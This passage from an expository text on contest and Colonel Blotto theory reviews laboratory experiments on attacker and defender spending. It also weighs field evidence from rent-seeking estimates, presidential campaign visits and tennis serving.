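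Kovenock and colleagues think the attackers followed a simple rule of attacking one target because they needed to win only one. This would also explain why they came so close to equilibrium when the larger investment always won. If so, the close fit was partly luck, and a researcher who had run only that half of the experiment would have overrated the theory.

It is less clear that the rule reduced the attackers' earnings much. Kovenock and colleagues matched the attacks with randomly chosen defences from the experiment, leaving out anyone who spent more than twice the predicted amount. With the smaller prize, attacks on a single target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. But attackers who spread their tokens were more likely to overspend. With everyone included, the averages are 2.8 and 3.1 tokens, and with the larger prize single-target attacks earned slightly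 more than attacks on all four.

When the attacker's prize doubled, students playing attackers spent more and succeeded more often, as predicted. Defenders spent less under the larger-wins rule, also as predicted, but not under the lottery rule. Predictions about changes were more accurate than predictions about levels, and overspending was again mostly larger under the lottery rule.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

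Field tests need data that real contests rarely provide, such as the value of the prize. As an example of spending on political favours, Gneezy and Smorodinsky mention Anne Krueger's 1974 estimate that government controls cost India about 7 per cent of its national product a year. But Krueger added up the value of the licences and assumed that firms spent about that much to get them, so her estimate can't show whether they overspent.

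Presidential campaigns come closer to a usable test, because journalists record where candidates go. David Strömberg modelled how candidates should divide their time among the American states to maximise their chance of winning the Electoral College. In 2008 he reported a correlation of 0.9 between the model's predictions and the candidates' actual visits in the 2000 and 2004 elections. Luck plays a large part in his model, so the result tests the theory of contests where investing more only improves the odds, rather than those where the larger investment always wins. The correlation would also be high if campaign managers sent candidates to large, closely divided states without solving any game.

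The best evidence on randomising comes from sport, although serving in tennis involves no investment. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top players won points at about the same rate whichever side they served to, as a mixed equilibrium requires. But the players switched sides more often than chance would produce. In the Blotto experiment, students matched with strangers made the opposite mistake and repeated their choices too often.

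A test of the Blotto model would require data on both sides' spending on every front, including fronts that one side abandoned. Even then, shared information could mislead the researcher. If both campaigns see the same poll and move money to the same state, their choices will look linked even though neither has seen the other's plan.

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that their experiment may help explain why periods of intense terrorism are rare. An attacker who needs only one success has a reason to strike only occasionally, even with ample resources. The usual explanation is that terrorists lack the resources to attack everywhere at once. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from records of attacks, since both predict few attacks and nobody outside a terrorist group knows its budget.

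Experimenters know the stakes in the laboratory, but those stakes are tiny. Ernst and Thöni's students competed for one Swiss franc at a time, and a show-up fee covered their losses. A dollar's worth of pleasure in winning can double the value of such a prize, but would hardly affect a contest for a 10 million euro licence. A firm that kept making losses as the students did would eventually run out of money, so the firms that remain may bid more carefully. But a company may fight only one contest of that size in a decade, and Gneezy and Smorodinsky's students bid worst in the first round.
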